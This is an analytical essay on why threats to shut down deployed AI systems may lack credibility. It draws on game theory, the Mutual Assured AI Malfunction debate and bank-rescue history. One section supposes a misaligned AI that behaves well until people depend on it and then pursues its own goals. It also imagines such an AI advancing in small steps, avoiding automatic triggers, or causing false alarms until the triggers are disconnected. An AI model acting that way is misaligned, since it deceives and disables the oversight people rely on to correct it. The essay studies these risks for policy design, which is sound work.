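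The first two options would cause very large collateral damage and have a low chance of success, and both factors raise the action threshold. Suppose shutting down the internet does 80 units of damage and has a 30% chance of preventing a loss of 100. The threshold would be 267%, so no evidence could justify the shutdown. If the loss were 10,000, the threshold would be 2.7%. These options could make sense only to prevent something close to the end of civilisation, and only if people expected to be better placed than the AI to survive afterwards.

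Vermeer's study is preliminary, and he deliberately left out more local measures, such as cutting the power to particular data centres, and measures that need lengthy negotiation with other countries. He expects narrower measures to be better where officials can identify specific targets. He also argues that countries that had planned together before a crisis could respond quickly at local, regional and national level, with less collateral damage than a single country acting on the whole world. Officials would still have to use the narrower measures before the system had spread, when the evidence against it would probably be weaker.

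## Why might nobody believe a threat to shut AI down?

A government that threatens to shut down an AI system hopes never to do it. If developers expect a shutdown when they break the rules, they follow the rules and the collateral damage never happens. But developers can estimate that damage too. Once they think the government could not bear it, they have less reason to follow the rules, even though the law is the same.

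### Threats that nobody would want to carry out

The economist Thomas Schelling studied such threats in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1980, first published in 1960). A threat is credible if its maker would have reason to carry it out if the time came. Someone who threatens to fight back if attacked is only announcing what they would do anyway. But a driver who threatens to ram a car that does not give way would have no reason to do it, because the crash would hurt both drivers and come too late to win the right of way. That threat can work only if the other driver believes it.

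In 1965 the German economist Reinhard Selten devised a precise test of credibility, which economists now call subgame perfection. Each player has a plan for every situation that could arise. The plans pass the test if no player would gain by abandoning their plan in any of those situations, including those the plans are meant to prevent. Economists apply the test by backward induction, working out what the last player to move would do, then what the player before them would do given that, and so on back to the start.

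Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott showed in *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977) that people can have good reason to disbelieve a government that is neither weak nor dishonest. In one of their examples, a government wants to keep people from building houses on a flood plain, so it announces that it will never pay for flood defences. But once enough houses stand there, the defences are worth their cost, and the government builds them. People who foresee this ignore the announcement. The plan was the best one available when the government made it, but not when the time came to stick to it. Governments that promise to let large banks fail, and then rescue them, are in much the same position.

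### The shutdown game

Suppose a developer can comply with a safety rule or breach it. If it breaches the rule, the government can shut down its AI system or tolerate the breach. The payoffs below are invented, and higher numbers are better.

| What happens | Developer's payoff | Government's payoff while dependence is low | Government's payoff once dependence is high |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer complies | 2 | 5 | 5 |
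| The developer breaches the rule and the government tolerates it | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| The developer breaches the rule and the government shuts the system down | −5 | 3 | −4 |

Backward induction starts with the government's decision. If a breach occurs while few people depend on the system, the government gets 3 from a shutdown and 2 from tolerating the breach, so it would shut the system down. The developer therefore expects −5 from a breach and 2 from compliance, and complies. Once many people depend on the system, a shutdown would give the government −4, so it would tolerate a breach. The developer now expects 4 from a breach and breaches the rule. The government ends up with 2 instead of 5, although neither the law nor the developer's preferences have changed.

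The government could insist that it would shut the system down regardless. If the developer believed this, it would comply, and the government would never have to carry out the threat. But the plan fails Selten's test because the government would abandon it as soon as a breach occurred, and a developer that knows the payoffs would know this.

A little dependence is enough to undermine the threat. The government's payoff from a shutdown falls by 7 between the two stages, but the threat fails after any drop of more than 1. The developer complies fully until then, so a government that judged its threat by its inspection records would see no violations until the first one it could not punish. The developer also gains 2 when the threat fails, which gives it a reason to encourage dependence. Free trials and low introductory prices increase dependence even if the developer does not plan it.

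In reality, developers don't know a government's payoffs exactly. Suppose that the developer thinks a shutdown has probability $q$. A breach is then worth

$$4(1-q) - 5q = 4 - 9q,$$

which is less than the 2 from compliance if $q$ is above about 22%. The government may therefore be able to deter a breach even if it would probably back down. Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, imagines a man who knocks at a door and threatens to stab himself unless he gets $10. He is more likely to get it if his eyes are bloodshot. Similarly, a government facing a furious public might be more believable than one that always weighs costs calmly, because it might order a shutdown that it would later regret.

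A harsher punishment can deter even when it is less likely. If a shutdown gave the developer a payoff of −50, a 4% chance of shutdown would be enough to deter it. Nuclear threats work partly because even a small chance of a catastrophic loss gets people's attention, as Karl Mueller argues in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection of papers from RAND and the University of Pennsylvania. But people may dismiss a threat that seems too extreme, such as Schelling's example of prison for overtime parking.

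### Making it costly to back down

A government can restore its threat by changing its own payoffs. If it loses an amount $k$ whenever it tolerates a breach, it gets $2 - k$ from backing down and still gets −4 from a shutdown. It will carry out the threat if

$$-4 > 2 - k, \qquad \text{which means} \qquad k > 6.$$

The developer then complies, and the government gets 5 without incurring $k$ or shutting anything down. A commitment device is an arrangement made in advance that penalizes backing down or makes it impossible. Schelling writes that "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself".

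He illustrates this with someone buying a house that is worth $20,000 to them. If the buyer makes an enforceable bet that they will forfeit $5,000 if they pay more than $16,000, a price of $17,000 would cost them $22,000 in total. The seller has to accept $16,000 or lose the sale. But the seller could also pay the other party to the bet a modest sum to cancel it. A government's commitment has the same weakness, because a parliament that created the penalty for backing down can usually repeal it.

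A commitment that is too weak is worse than none. If $k$ is 4, the government gets −2 from backing down, which is still better than the −4 from carrying out the threat. The developer foresees this and breaches the rule, and the government backs down and loses 4 more than it would have without the commitment.

#### Automatic triggers

The most direct way to commit to a threat is to take the decision away from officials. For example, a system's licence could lapse automatically if its developer failed an inspection. Schelling advises leaving as little room as possible for judgement, because after a breach both sides will want an excuse to avoid the punishment. He also recommends punishing visible acts rather than intentions, even if the acts do no harm in themselves, such as carrying weapons rather than using them. For AI, the penalty might therefore be triggered when a developer switches off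 its activity logs, which is easier to establish than the misbehaviour those logs would have recorded.

The main danger is a false alarm. Suppose that the trigger always catches a breach, so the developer complies, but that it has a probability $f$ each year of shutting down a system whose developer has done nothing wrong. If that costs the government as much as any other shutdown once dependence is high, its expected payoff is

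$$5(1-f) - 4f = 5 - 9f.$$

Without a trigger, the government would get 2, so the trigger does more harm than good if $f$, the yearly chance of a false alarm, is above a third. If a monthly test wrongly flags a safe system 1% of the time, that chance is about 11% and the government gets 4. If it does so 5% of the time, the chance is 46% and the government gets less than 1.

Officials who worry about false alarms will want a way to override the trigger. But an override gives them back the choice that the trigger was supposed to remove, and the developer knows it. Mueller, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, mentions the extreme case, strategist Herman Kahn's imagined doomsday machine, which would retaliate with no human involved. Nobody could stop it from responding to an attack, or to a mistake. An override that required a parliamentary vote would be a compromise, since it would let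 people correct an obvious error but make it slow and embarrassing to let a guilty developer off.

#### Delegation to an independent body

A government can also hand the decision to someone with different incentives. Schelling suggests an agent whose salary or reputation depends on carrying out the threat and who isn't responsible for the further losses. Similarly, insurance companies threaten to sue motorists more convincingly than private citizens do because they have a reputation to protect in later cases.

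This body's threat would be credible only if it ignored more than 85% of the additional harm that a shutdown would do to hospitals and everyone else who had come to depend on the system. In the shutdown game, high dependence adds 7 to the harm from a shutdown. If the body counts only a share $s$ of that added harm, it gets $3 - 7s$ from a shutdown, and its threat is credible only if $s$ is below one seventh. A legislature might reasonably refuse to create such a body, or abolish it the first time it acted. A body that cared more about enforcing the rule could count more of the harm and still make a credible threat.

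#### Staked reputation

A government that publicly says it will not tolerate breaches loses face if it does, and loses more if other developers are watching. Suppose that all the other developers it supervises would breach the rule too if it tolerated the first breach, but would comply if it shut down the first offender. Its payoff from each of them is 5 if they comply and 2 if they breach. Shutting down the first offender lowers the government's payoff from that developer by 6 compared with tolerating the breach, but raises its payoff from each of the others by 3, so it is worthwhile if there are at least three others.

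Selten found a problem with this reasoning in 1978. If everyone knows which developer will come last, the government has no reason to punish that one, because there is nobody left to deter. It then has no reason to punish the one before, and so on back to the first. He called this a paradox because reputations do deter people. One explanation is that developers are never sure what the government would do, and each punishment makes them think it is more willing to punish again. But only a few companies build frontier models, so a government has few chances to earn a reputation for toughness, and each is very expensive.

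Leaders also break public promises. Mueller says there are many examples from the past decade of American and Russian leaders not carrying out their threats. Schelling notes that a negotiator who backs down needs an excuse, and that the opponent will often help find one. With the hospitals' triage model, the company has already supplied an excuse by disputing that the model gave false accounts of its actions. The regulator can accept the company's version and claim that it never backed down. The opposite danger is that a government goes through with a harmful shutdown mainly to avoid looking weak.

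#### Small early penalties

Threats are easier to believe if they are small. Schelling's example is foreign aid. A donor that threatens to end all its aid if the recipient misuses some of it will probably not be believed, because ending the aid would hurt both. If the donor instead cuts the aid slightly after each small misuse, the recipient soon learns that the donor is serious.

Suppose that the government can impose any fraction $x$ of a full shutdown, and that both sides' losses shrink in proportion. A breach is then worth $4 - 9x$ to the developer, so just over 22% of a shutdown is enough to deter it. This reduces the government's loss from 6 to about 1.3. The government still prefers to do nothing, but $k$ now has to exceed only about 1.3, and a modest loss of face might be enough for that.

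Legislators can write penalties into law beforehand, as in the proposed AI Kill Switch Act. But a rich developer may treat a small penalty as a cost of doing business, and a graduated measure may leave a dangerous system largely running. Fining the company in the triage case would give it a reason to behave better next time, but would not stop a model that was already deceiving its supervisors.

### If the AI system itself foresees the reluctance

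A misaligned AI that could plan ahead might be in the same position as a company threatened with a shutdown. While people depended on it little, it would behave well because they would shut it down if they caught it misbehaving. Once they depended on it heavily, it could pursue its own goals and expect them to put up with it. It would only need to estimate how much a shutdown would hurt, not hide its behaviour perfectly or copy itself to other computers. A model that sorts patients for most of a country's hospitals might be able to estimate the harm better than the health minister.

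A well-aligned system and a patient misaligned one would both behave well in the early years, so good behaviour then would be poor evidence that a system was safe. The likelihood ratio would be close to 1, and the regulator should hardly change their estimate of the danger.

Shutting down a company's product mainly punishes the company, whereas shutting down a dangerous AI system would also remove the danger. If officials recognised that a system was seriously dangerous, tolerating it might be worth −10 to them, so a shutdown at −4 would be the better choice and the threat would be credible again. A system that understood this would avoid doing anything that made tolerating it look worse than −4. Schelling observes that when the only available punishment is a large one, the threatened party can advance in small steps, none dramatic enough to provoke it. People who could only switch a system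 off entirely would be vulnerable to this tactic, and would do better if they could also slow it down or remove some of its permissions.

Commitment devices might work less well against a capable AI than against a company. The AI could learn exactly what sets off an automatic trigger and avoid doing it, or cause false alarms on purpose until people disconnect the trigger. And an AI that did not mind being shut down, perhaps because it expected its developer to restart it, would not respond to the threat.

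But people are hard to predict. A system with the developer's payoffs would misbehave only if it were at least 78% sure that people would back down. If it thought they might carry out the threat in panic or anger, it could decide to keep behaving. This is conjecture about systems capable of long-term planning, which may not weigh threats this way.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Threats between countries work differently, because the country making the threat doesn't depend on the system it threatens to stop. Hendrycks and colleagues call their proposal for such threats Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which neither side attacks because the other could still destroy it in return. Under MAIM, a state that made an aggressive bid for AI dominance would expect rivals to sabotage the project before it succeeded. Hendrycks and colleagues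 see this as the default relationship between AI powers, and want states to make it more stable by agreeing on steps of escalation.

The prospect of American retaliation might make a Chinese threat of sabotage less believable, but growing American dependence on AI would not. Retaliation takes the place of collateral cost in the action threshold. Suppose a state would lose 100 if a rival dominated it, and sabotage has an even chance of preventing that. If the state would lose 10 from retaliation, it should act once domination is more than 20% likely. If it would lose 60, the threshold is 120%, so it should never act.

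Most of the argument over MAIM concerns the size of these numbers. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, argue that a state with sole access to superintelligence could dominate everyone else, perhaps by neutralising their nuclear weapons. If so, sabotage would be self-defence, and a state that threatened it would only be announcing what it would do anyway. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, doubt that states will be so sure of the danger. They also point out that the United States said in 2018 that it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons, so Chinese leaders might prefer the risk of American domination to the risk of nuclear war.

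Sabotage might also fail. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, says that neither country could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons, so the basic threat isn't credible. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the most advanced projects need enormous data centres that are hard to hide underground, and that most developers have lax security. These claims are partly compatible, since a state might be able to delay one training run but not cripple a whole industry.

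States would also have to know when to act. Nuclear missiles in flight are unmistakable, but AI improves gradually, and Wildeford and Delaney ask where China would draw the line. Mueller adds that a precise line lets a rival go right up to it safely. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest drawing the line at fully automated AI research, in which huge numbers of AI systems develop their successors without people. They think a rival would have months or years to respond. They also think some vagueness is useful, because no state has taken down the American power grid with a cyberattack even though nobody has said exactly which attacks would provoke retaliation.

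A rival's progress may be hard to see from outside, as AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues. According to *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), security at AI projects would have to be good enough to keep the technology from terrorists and criminals, but poor enough for foreign governments to watch the projects and sabotage them. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) adds that the threat works only if the important people on both sides already believe in it, and that improvements in hardware and algorithms would probably make any such arrangement temporary.

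Even a threat that everyone believed might not deter. Hendrycks and Khoja quote an objection from Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, that a state which halts its project loses about as much as one whose project is sabotaged. If that is right, the state might as well carry on and hope the sabotage fails. In the shutdown game, this would be like giving the developer a payoff of 2 both for complying and for being shut down. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the threat would still be useful, because it would push a determined rival towards less risky methods and force it to spend money protecting its data centres.

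The most believable forms of sabotage are probably the least effective. A covert cyberattack that spoils a training run is inexpensive, and the victim may not know whom to blame. But Mueller notes that attacks small enough to conceal may do limited damage. A missile strike would do more damage but could provoke catastrophic retaliation. MAIM might therefore slow a dangerous project for a while, but it is much less likely to stop one permanently.

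Critics of MAIM favour making AI industries harder to attack. Mazarr recommends hiding and dispersing parts of them, along with mutual promises not to strike first. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy*, also want to make the American AI industry more resilient to deter attacks. This could reduce the risk of war, but it might also make a dangerous AI system harder to stop, because a government would have to switch off data centres spread over many protected sites.

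### Stopping alone and stopping together

Rivalry between countries also makes it harder for a government to threaten its own developers. Suppose two governments each face a breach by a developer at home while dependence on AI is low, so that a shutdown is worth 3 and tolerating the breach is worth 2. Suppose also that a country that shuts down its AI while its rival carries on loses 2 by falling behind, and the rival gains 2.

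| | The other government tolerates its breach | The other government shuts its system down |
|---|---|---|
| **This government tolerates its breach** | 2 | 4 |
| **This government shuts its system down** | 1 | 3 |

A government that expects its rival to carry on gets a payoff of 1 from a shutdown and 2 from tolerating the breach. Its threat is therefore no longer credible, even though few people depend on AI yet, and its developer can safely breach the rule. Hendrycks and colleagues also expect rivalry to make leaders tolerate more risk. If both governments shut their systems down, each gets 3, compared with 2 if neither does, so both could want a joint shutdown that neither would order alone.

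The two governments would still be tempted to cheat, because each does better by tolerating a breach, whatever the other does. A simple promise to stop therefore isn't credible either. An agreement can hold if they face the same decision repeatedly and each resumes as soon as it catches the other cheating. A government that cheats then gains 1 in the first round and loses 1 in every later round, so keeping the agreement is worthwhile if each government values the next round at least half as much as the current one. If cheating goes unnoticed for two rounds, each has to value the next round at least 71% as much.

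Joint stops therefore need verification to be credible, and verification is difficult for AI. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, also in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, argue that military and civilian AI are often practically identical, so checking compliance would mean prying into a rival's military and economic secrets. They suggest that leading states and companies form a cartel that enforces standards for telling the two apart, for example by requiring different hardware. But if a stop also covered civilian systems, inspectors would need to check whether data centres were running at all, and perhaps what they were running. Hendrycks and Khoja think states will accept such checks only under pressure, and that the threat of sabotage could provide it.

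Repetition doesn't help if a single round of cheating could win the race, because the cheater would have no later rounds to worry about. So an agreement is easiest to keep while both countries believe the race is long and neither is about to win.

Even perfect verification would remove only the part of the loss from a shutdown that comes from falling behind the other government. Once dependence on AI is high, each government gets a payoff of −4 from a joint shutdown and 2 from tolerating the breaches, so both would leave the systems running even if they trusted each other completely.

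## What does the rescue of failing banks show about systems too costly to close?

A government can lawfully close a bank by taking away its licence, much as the regulator in the triage case could order the developer to stop its model. Governments have closed many small banks, but they have usually rescued very large ones that got into trouble, often after promising not to. Economists call a firm too big to fail if its collapse would do so much damage that governments rescue it. Regulators have struggled with such firms for decades, so banking offers much more evidence than AI about what officials do with a power they are very reluctant to use.

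### Why a state rescues a bank it could close

Banks lend out most of the money people deposit, often for years, but promise to return deposits on demand. If too many depositors ask for their money at once, even a sound bank can run out of cash. Closing it can cause other banks to fail, which economists call contagion, because its lenders may not get their money back and depositors at similar banks may rush to withdraw theirs. Banks also provide services that people can't do without for long, such as paying wages and lending to shops. Kathleen Day, who has written a book on financial crises, told Marketplace's *The history of too big to fail* (2023) that "too big to fail" should be "too essential to fail".

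Officials also have to decide quickly and with poor information. They often have only a weekend, while markets are closed, to work out what a bank's loans are worth and who would lose money if it failed. Suppose a rescue would cost 5, and closing the bank would cost 1 if the trouble did not spread and 100 if it did. The rescue is cheaper on average if the probability of contagion is above about 4%, and officials can rarely establish that it is lower before markets reopen. Uncertainty about the damage from a closure therefore makes them more likely to keep a bank open, and uncertainty about an AI model's danger similarly favours keeping it running.

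### Continental Illinois, 1984

Continental Illinois, in Chicago, was the seventh-largest bank in the United States. It had bought about $1 billion of oil and gas loans from Penn Square, a small Oklahoma bank that failed in July 1982. That year, Federal Reserve chairman Paul Volcker urged Continental's directors to change its management and lending, according to *Continental Illinois and “Too Big to Fail”*, a history by the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures American deposits and deals with failed banks. The directors refused, and said the regulators would be blamed if the bank collapsed. William Isaac, then the FDIC's chairman, later said that it takes "real gumption" for a regulator to accept that responsibility with one of the world's biggest banks, because "No one knows what will happen." The bank signed a formal agreement to improve its lending in 1983, but the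 regulators did not force out its top managers.

A run began around 7 May 1984, and Continental lost about 30% of its funding in ten days, as Federal Reserve History's *Continental Illinois* recounts. On 17 May, regulators announced a $2 billion loan and promised to protect every depositor and general creditor, although the law insured deposits only up to $100,000. They spent two months looking for a bank to take over Continental but found none. In July the FDIC agreed to buy $4.5 billion of Continental's bad loans and put in $1 billion of capital, which gave it 80% of the holding company. Shareholders lost almost everything and the top managers lost their jobs, so the rescue mainly helped the bank's depositors and lenders. The rescue eventually cost the FDIC about $1.1 billion.

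The regulators mainly feared contagion. Almost 2,300 smaller banks had money in Continental. The FDIC calculated that 66 of them had put in more than their equity capital (the owners' money that absorbs a bank's losses) and that another 113 had put in more than half of it. Staff of the House Banking Committee objected that these figures ignored deposit insurance and what the smaller banks would recover from the sale of Continental's assets. Isaac replied that the smaller banks would still have lost more than $1 billion, that some would have failed, and that a long liquidation would have frozen their money. Researchers later looked at other banks' share prices for signs that investors had expected contagion. Federal Reserve History calls the evidence mixed but generally weak. However, investors who expected a rescue would have had little reason to sell.

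The FDIC had been testing a stricter way to close banks, in which large depositors immediately got back only the share of their money that the agency expected to recover. It had used this method on 13 small banks in 1983 and 1984, and hoped to extend it to banks of all sizes. The rescue of Continental effectively ended the experiment. The 13 closures were poor evidence of what would happen with a large bank, just as a developer's good behaviour while few people depend on its system is poor evidence of how it will behave when many do.

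When Congress questioned C. T. Conover, who supervised national banks, he admitted that regulators had no way to let the largest ones fail. Congressman Stewart McKinney replied that there was a new kind of bank, called "too big to fail". But *Origins of too big to fail policy*, a Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland working paper, traces such rescues to the 1970s and argues that regulators' earlier decisions made this one predictable. E. Gerald Corrigan, president of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, later proposed leaving banks unsure whether the state would save them. William Seidman, Isaac's successor, wrote that the markets always knew the state would save the largest.

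In 1991 Congress limited bank rescues by requiring the FDIC to deal with each failed bank in the cheapest way. The FDIC can make an exception only if two thirds of its board, two thirds of the Federal Reserve's board and the Treasury secretary, who must first consult the president, agree that the cheapest way would endanger the financial system. Uninsured depositors went unprotected in 19% of bank failures and rescues between 1986 and 1991, and in 62% between 1992 and 1994. No very large bank failed in the later period, so the law had not yet been tested on one.

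### Lehman Brothers and AIG, 2008

In September 2008, American officials let one huge firm fail and rescued another the next day. Lehman Brothers, an investment bank with more than $600 billion of assets, had lost heavily on property. Officials spent a weekend looking for a buyer, but the British bank Barclays could not go ahead with a purchase, and Lehman filed for bankruptcy on Monday 15 September. On Tuesday, a large investment fund that savers had considered as safe as a bank account announced that it could not repay them in full because it held Lehman's debt. Investors began withdrawing money from similar funds.

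That same Tuesday, the Federal Reserve agreed to lend up to $85 billion to the insurance company AIG in return for almost 80% of its shares. AIG had sold banks around the world protection against losses on mortgage investments, so its failure could have hurt them all at once. The government eventually committed about $182 billion to AIG, and it got all its money back with a profit.

The officials said afterwards that the Federal Reserve could only lend against adequate collateral, which AIG had and Lehman did not. In his 2018 book *The Fed and Lehman Brothers*, the economist Laurence Ball argues that Lehman had enough collateral to survive on an emergency loan, and that officials let it fail partly because rescues were politically unpopular. If he is right, they chose to let Lehman fail, so the threat to let a large firm fail is not always empty. Economists also disagree about how much of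 the panic was due to Lehman. John Taylor, for example, blames the government's confusing response over the following days. Either way, officials rescued AIG about a day after they let Lehman fail.

### Why firms want to be in the same trouble as everyone else

The Hungarian economist János Kornai described around 1980 how firms behave when they expect a rescue. State-owned firms in socialist Hungary that lost money could usually get a subsidy, a tax cut or a loan, so their managers had little reason to control costs. Kornai called this a soft budget constraint. A government might sincerely intend to be strict, but when a factory is about to close, giving it a little more money often looks better than letting it close. Managers who foresee this become careless, even if their own firm never needs rescuing.

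Small firms can get the same protection by failing together, as Viral Acharya and Tanju Yorulmazer showed in *Too Many to Fail* (2007). A healthy bank can buy a single failed one, but when many fail at once, there are not enough healthy banks to buy them all, so the state has to rescue some.

Suppose two banks each choose an investment that pays 10 and has a 10% chance of failing and paying nothing. If only one bank fails, its owners get nothing and the other bank gains 3 by buying it cheaply. If both fail, the state rescues them and their owners keep 4. If the investments are unrelated, each bank can expect

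$$0.9 \times 10 + 0.09 \times 3 + 0.01 \times 4 = 9.31.$$

If the banks make the same investment, each can expect

$$0.9 \times 10 + 0.1 \times 4 = 9.40.$$

Both therefore prefer to copy each other, although this raises the chance that both fail from 1% to 10%.

Emmanuel Farhi and Jean Tirole reach a similar conclusion in *Collective Moral Hazard, Maturity Mismatch, and Systemic Bailouts* (2012). Moral hazard is the tendency to take more risk when someone else will bear the loss. They study help that reaches every bank at once, such as a cut in interest rates. A central bank would not distort the whole economy to save one bank, but it might do so if most banks were in trouble. So the more other banks rely on risky short-term borrowing, the safer it is for any one bank to do the same. A cautious bank would give up profits and gain little from the rescue.

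Users of AI could have a similar incentive. The regulator could stop the triage model and send patients elsewhere if only one hospital depended on it, but would hesitate if every hospital did. A hospital worried about losing its model would therefore be safer choosing the one all the others used. There is no evidence yet that buyers think this way, and many would choose the most popular model simply because it was good. Either way, their shared dependence on one model would be harder to end than separate dependence on several.

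### What lenders will pay for an expected rescue

Lenders who expect the state to repay them if a large bank fails will accept a lower interest rate from it than from an equally risky small bank. The International Monetary Fund's *Big Banks Benefit From Government Subsidies* (2014) estimates that in 2012 this implicit subsidy was worth up to $70 billion to the largest banks in the United States and up to $300 billion to those in the euro area. Independent Women's *The too big to fail advantage* (2014) quotes IMF estimates that the interest-rate advantage in 2013 was at least 15 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point) in the United States, 20 to 60 in the United Kingdom, 25 to 60 in Japan and 60 to 90 in the euro area. On $1 trillion of borrowing, 15 basis points are worth $1.5 billion a year and 90 are worth $9 billion.

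Researchers disagree even more about how the advantage has changed. The Financial Stability Board, an international body that coordinates financial regulators, compared the published studies in its *Evaluation of the Effects of Too-Big-To-Fail Reforms* (2021). Estimates of the fall since the peak of the 2008 crisis range from 9 to 350 basis points. Most studies found that the advantage was still larger than before the crisis, in one case by 243 basis points. The methods differ, and large banks can also borrow cheaply for other reasons, such as having more varied businesses.

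The Board's analysis found that the advantage was larger in countries whose governments had less debt, which makes sense if lenders consider whether a government can afford a rescue. The advantage also tended to rise when markets were more uncertain. Interest rates thus give a rough measure of whether lenders believe a threat to let a bank fail. There is no obvious equivalent measure for a threat to shut down an AI system.

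### Making it possible to close a large bank

After 2008, governments tried to make the failure of a large bank tolerable. They required the largest banks to hold more capital and supervised them more closely. They also gave authorities resolution powers to take over and restructure a failing bank outside ordinary bankruptcy. In the United States, large banks have to write living wills, which are plans for winding themselves down. The world's largest banks also have to issue debt that authorities can write off or turn into shares, so that lenders rather than taxpayers pay for a failure.

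Suppose a bank has assets of 1,000, funded by 60 from shareholders, 120 of this loss-absorbing debt and 820 of deposits. If it loses 90, the shareholders lose their 60 and the debt absorbs the other 30. The authorities turn the remaining 90 of debt into shares. The bank reopens on Monday with assets of 910, deposits of 820 and capital of 90. No depositor has lost anything, and the former lenders own the bank.

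This debt often comes from a holding company that owns the bank serving customers. The holding company's lenders then take the losses while the bank's branches stay open and its payments go through as usual. The reforms separate the firm, which can fail, from the services that have to continue.

The Financial Stability Board concluded in 2021 that the reforms had made banks more resilient and had produced net benefits for society. Lenders were charging holding companies more relative to the banks they owned, which suggests that they took possible losses seriously. But large banks' funding advantages were still at least as large as before the crisis. Governments had continued to use public money to support smaller banks, and the average globally important bank still had more than a thousand subsidiaries in over 40 jurisdictions. No one had yet tried the new powers in a system-wide crisis,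 and the Board did not rule out future political bailouts.

Economists disagree about how much the reforms achieved. Hellwig (2021), responding to a draft of the evaluation in *Twelve Years after the Financial Crisis*, argued that too big to fail "is still with us" and that the Board took too narrow a view of what capital does. Berndt, Duffie and Zhu (2025) are more optimistic in *The Decline of Too Big to Fail*. They estimate that wholesale borrowing costs the largest American banks about 170% more than before the crisis, after allowing for their risk of insolvency, which implies that lenders expect much larger losses if one of these banks gets close to insolvency. Their data run from 2001 to 2022, according to Australian National University's *CBE researchers publish in America's top economics journal*, so they do not cover what governments did in March 2023.

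### March 2023

Silicon Valley Bank was the 16th-largest bank in the United States, and most of its customers were technology firms and their staff. Customers had withdrawn $42 billion by the end of Thursday 9 March 2023, according to My Central Oregon's *Silicon Valley Bank collapse*. Regulators closed the bank on Friday. On Sunday they used the systemic-risk exception in a 1991 law to protect all deposits, including uninsured ones, at Silicon Valley Bank and at Signature Bank in New York. They said this would strengthen public confidence in the banking system, according to the announcement reproduced in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Treasury, Fed, and FDIC Issue Joint Statement* (2023). Congressional Research Service's *Bank Failures* (2023) describes the fear that trouble would otherwise spread to other banks and hurt the wider economy. The FDIC put the cost of protecting the uninsured deposits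 at about $16 billion that year, and other banks had to cover it.

The regulators closed both banks and did not protect their shareholders, but they did protect large depositors from losses that the law would normally have imposed on them. According to Quartz, the regulators had not treated either bank as systemically important until that weekend. Officials may therefore discover how much depends on an institution only when they are about to close it.

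Supervisors had also had plenty of warning about Silicon Valley Bank. In a review that April, Michael Barr, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, concluded that supervisors had not made the bank fix its problems quickly enough. The bank had 31 unresolved supervisory findings when it failed, about three times the average for similar banks.

Switzerland was better prepared for the failure of Credit Suisse, one of about 30 banks that regulators consider important to the global financial system. From the summer of 2022, the Swiss regulator, FINMA, asked the bank to prepare for a crisis, for example by getting ready to sell parts of its business. FINMA also had its own restructuring ready by March 2023. In an April 2023 report on the period before the collapse, FINMA gave Credit Suisse full marks for its resolution planning (Al Arabiya, *Credit Suisse crisis shows lessons to learn,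 Swiss watchdog says*, 2023).

By then Credit Suisse had agreed to a takeover by its rival UBS. The Swiss government had used emergency powers on Sunday 19 March to arrange the deal, worth about 3 billion francs. It guaranteed up to 9 billion francs of UBS's possible losses and backed much larger emergency loans. The Swiss regulator FINMA (2023) explained that a takeover was the fastest way to stabilise the situation and less risky than restructuring the bank through resolution. FINMA had always described resolution as a last resort in case a takeover failed, according to finews.asia's *FSB: Other Options Existed for Credit Suisse Takeover*.

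The Swiss government's Expert Group on Banking Stability wrote that the Credit Suisse episode had raised doubts about whether the too-big-to-fail rules were viable. The Financial Stability Board was more favourable in October 2023. BusinessLIVE's *Switzerland was right to back Credit Suisse rescue plan, report notes* (2023) reports the Board's finding that the restructuring could have worked, though probably not without public money, and had given the authorities a real alternative. Swissinfo reported that FINMA's chief executive, Urban Angehrn, had made much the same point in the regulator's annual report on five Swiss banks, saying that the authorities had options "that simply did not exist ten years ago".

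In December 2024, a parliamentary inquiry blamed years of mismanagement at the bank and criticised FINMA for relaxing capital requirements, but accepted that the authorities had prevented a global financial crisis, according to a summary by INSOL Europe, an association of insolvency specialists. FINMA says it used its legal powers to the full before the collapse and has asked for stronger ones, including the power to impose fines, according to Swissinfo.

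The claim that the plan improved the outcome is plausible but hard to test. The plan would have limited the damage if UBS had refused, and it may have helped the government bargain, but UBS presumably knew that the government was reluctant to use it. The plan may still have been usable even though officials found a better option, but nobody knows whether they would have used it if UBS had refused. The takeover was possible only because Switzerland had a second global bank. It now has only one, so it could not solve the next crisis in the same way.

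### Rescuing a company is different from keeping its AI running

A company that is too big to fail differs from a deployed AI system that is too costly to stop. A developer can receive a bailout and still switch off its models, or it can go bankrupt while a buyer keeps them running.

| | The AI system keeps running | The AI system stops |
|---|---|---|
| **The company survives** | Customers notice nothing | The government could lend to the developer while its model is switched off |
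| **The company fails** | A rival or an administrator could take over the models | Customers lose the service and investors lose their money |

Bank reforms aim for the bottom left of this table, where the owners and lenders lose their money but customers are still served. A regulator who thinks a model is misaligned needs an outcome in the right-hand column, where the service stops. A living will modelled on those for banks might therefore make an AI company's bankruptcy less disruptive without making its model any easier to stop.

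In November 2025, a dispute over government support for OpenAI was about the company, not its models. Sarah Friar, OpenAI's chief financial officer, suggested on 5 November that a federal "backstop", or guarantee, could lower the cost of financing and let borrowers take on more debt, according to DQIndia's *Does OpenAI thinks the government need to backstop the future?* (2025). She withdrew the remark the same day, writing that the company was not seeking a government backstop for its infrastructure commitments. The next day, David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI, ruled out a federal bailout. He said the country had at least five major companies building frontier models and that "If one fails, others will take its place", according to Dataconomy's *Altman rejects idea of federal bailout after CFO floats backstop proposal* (2025).

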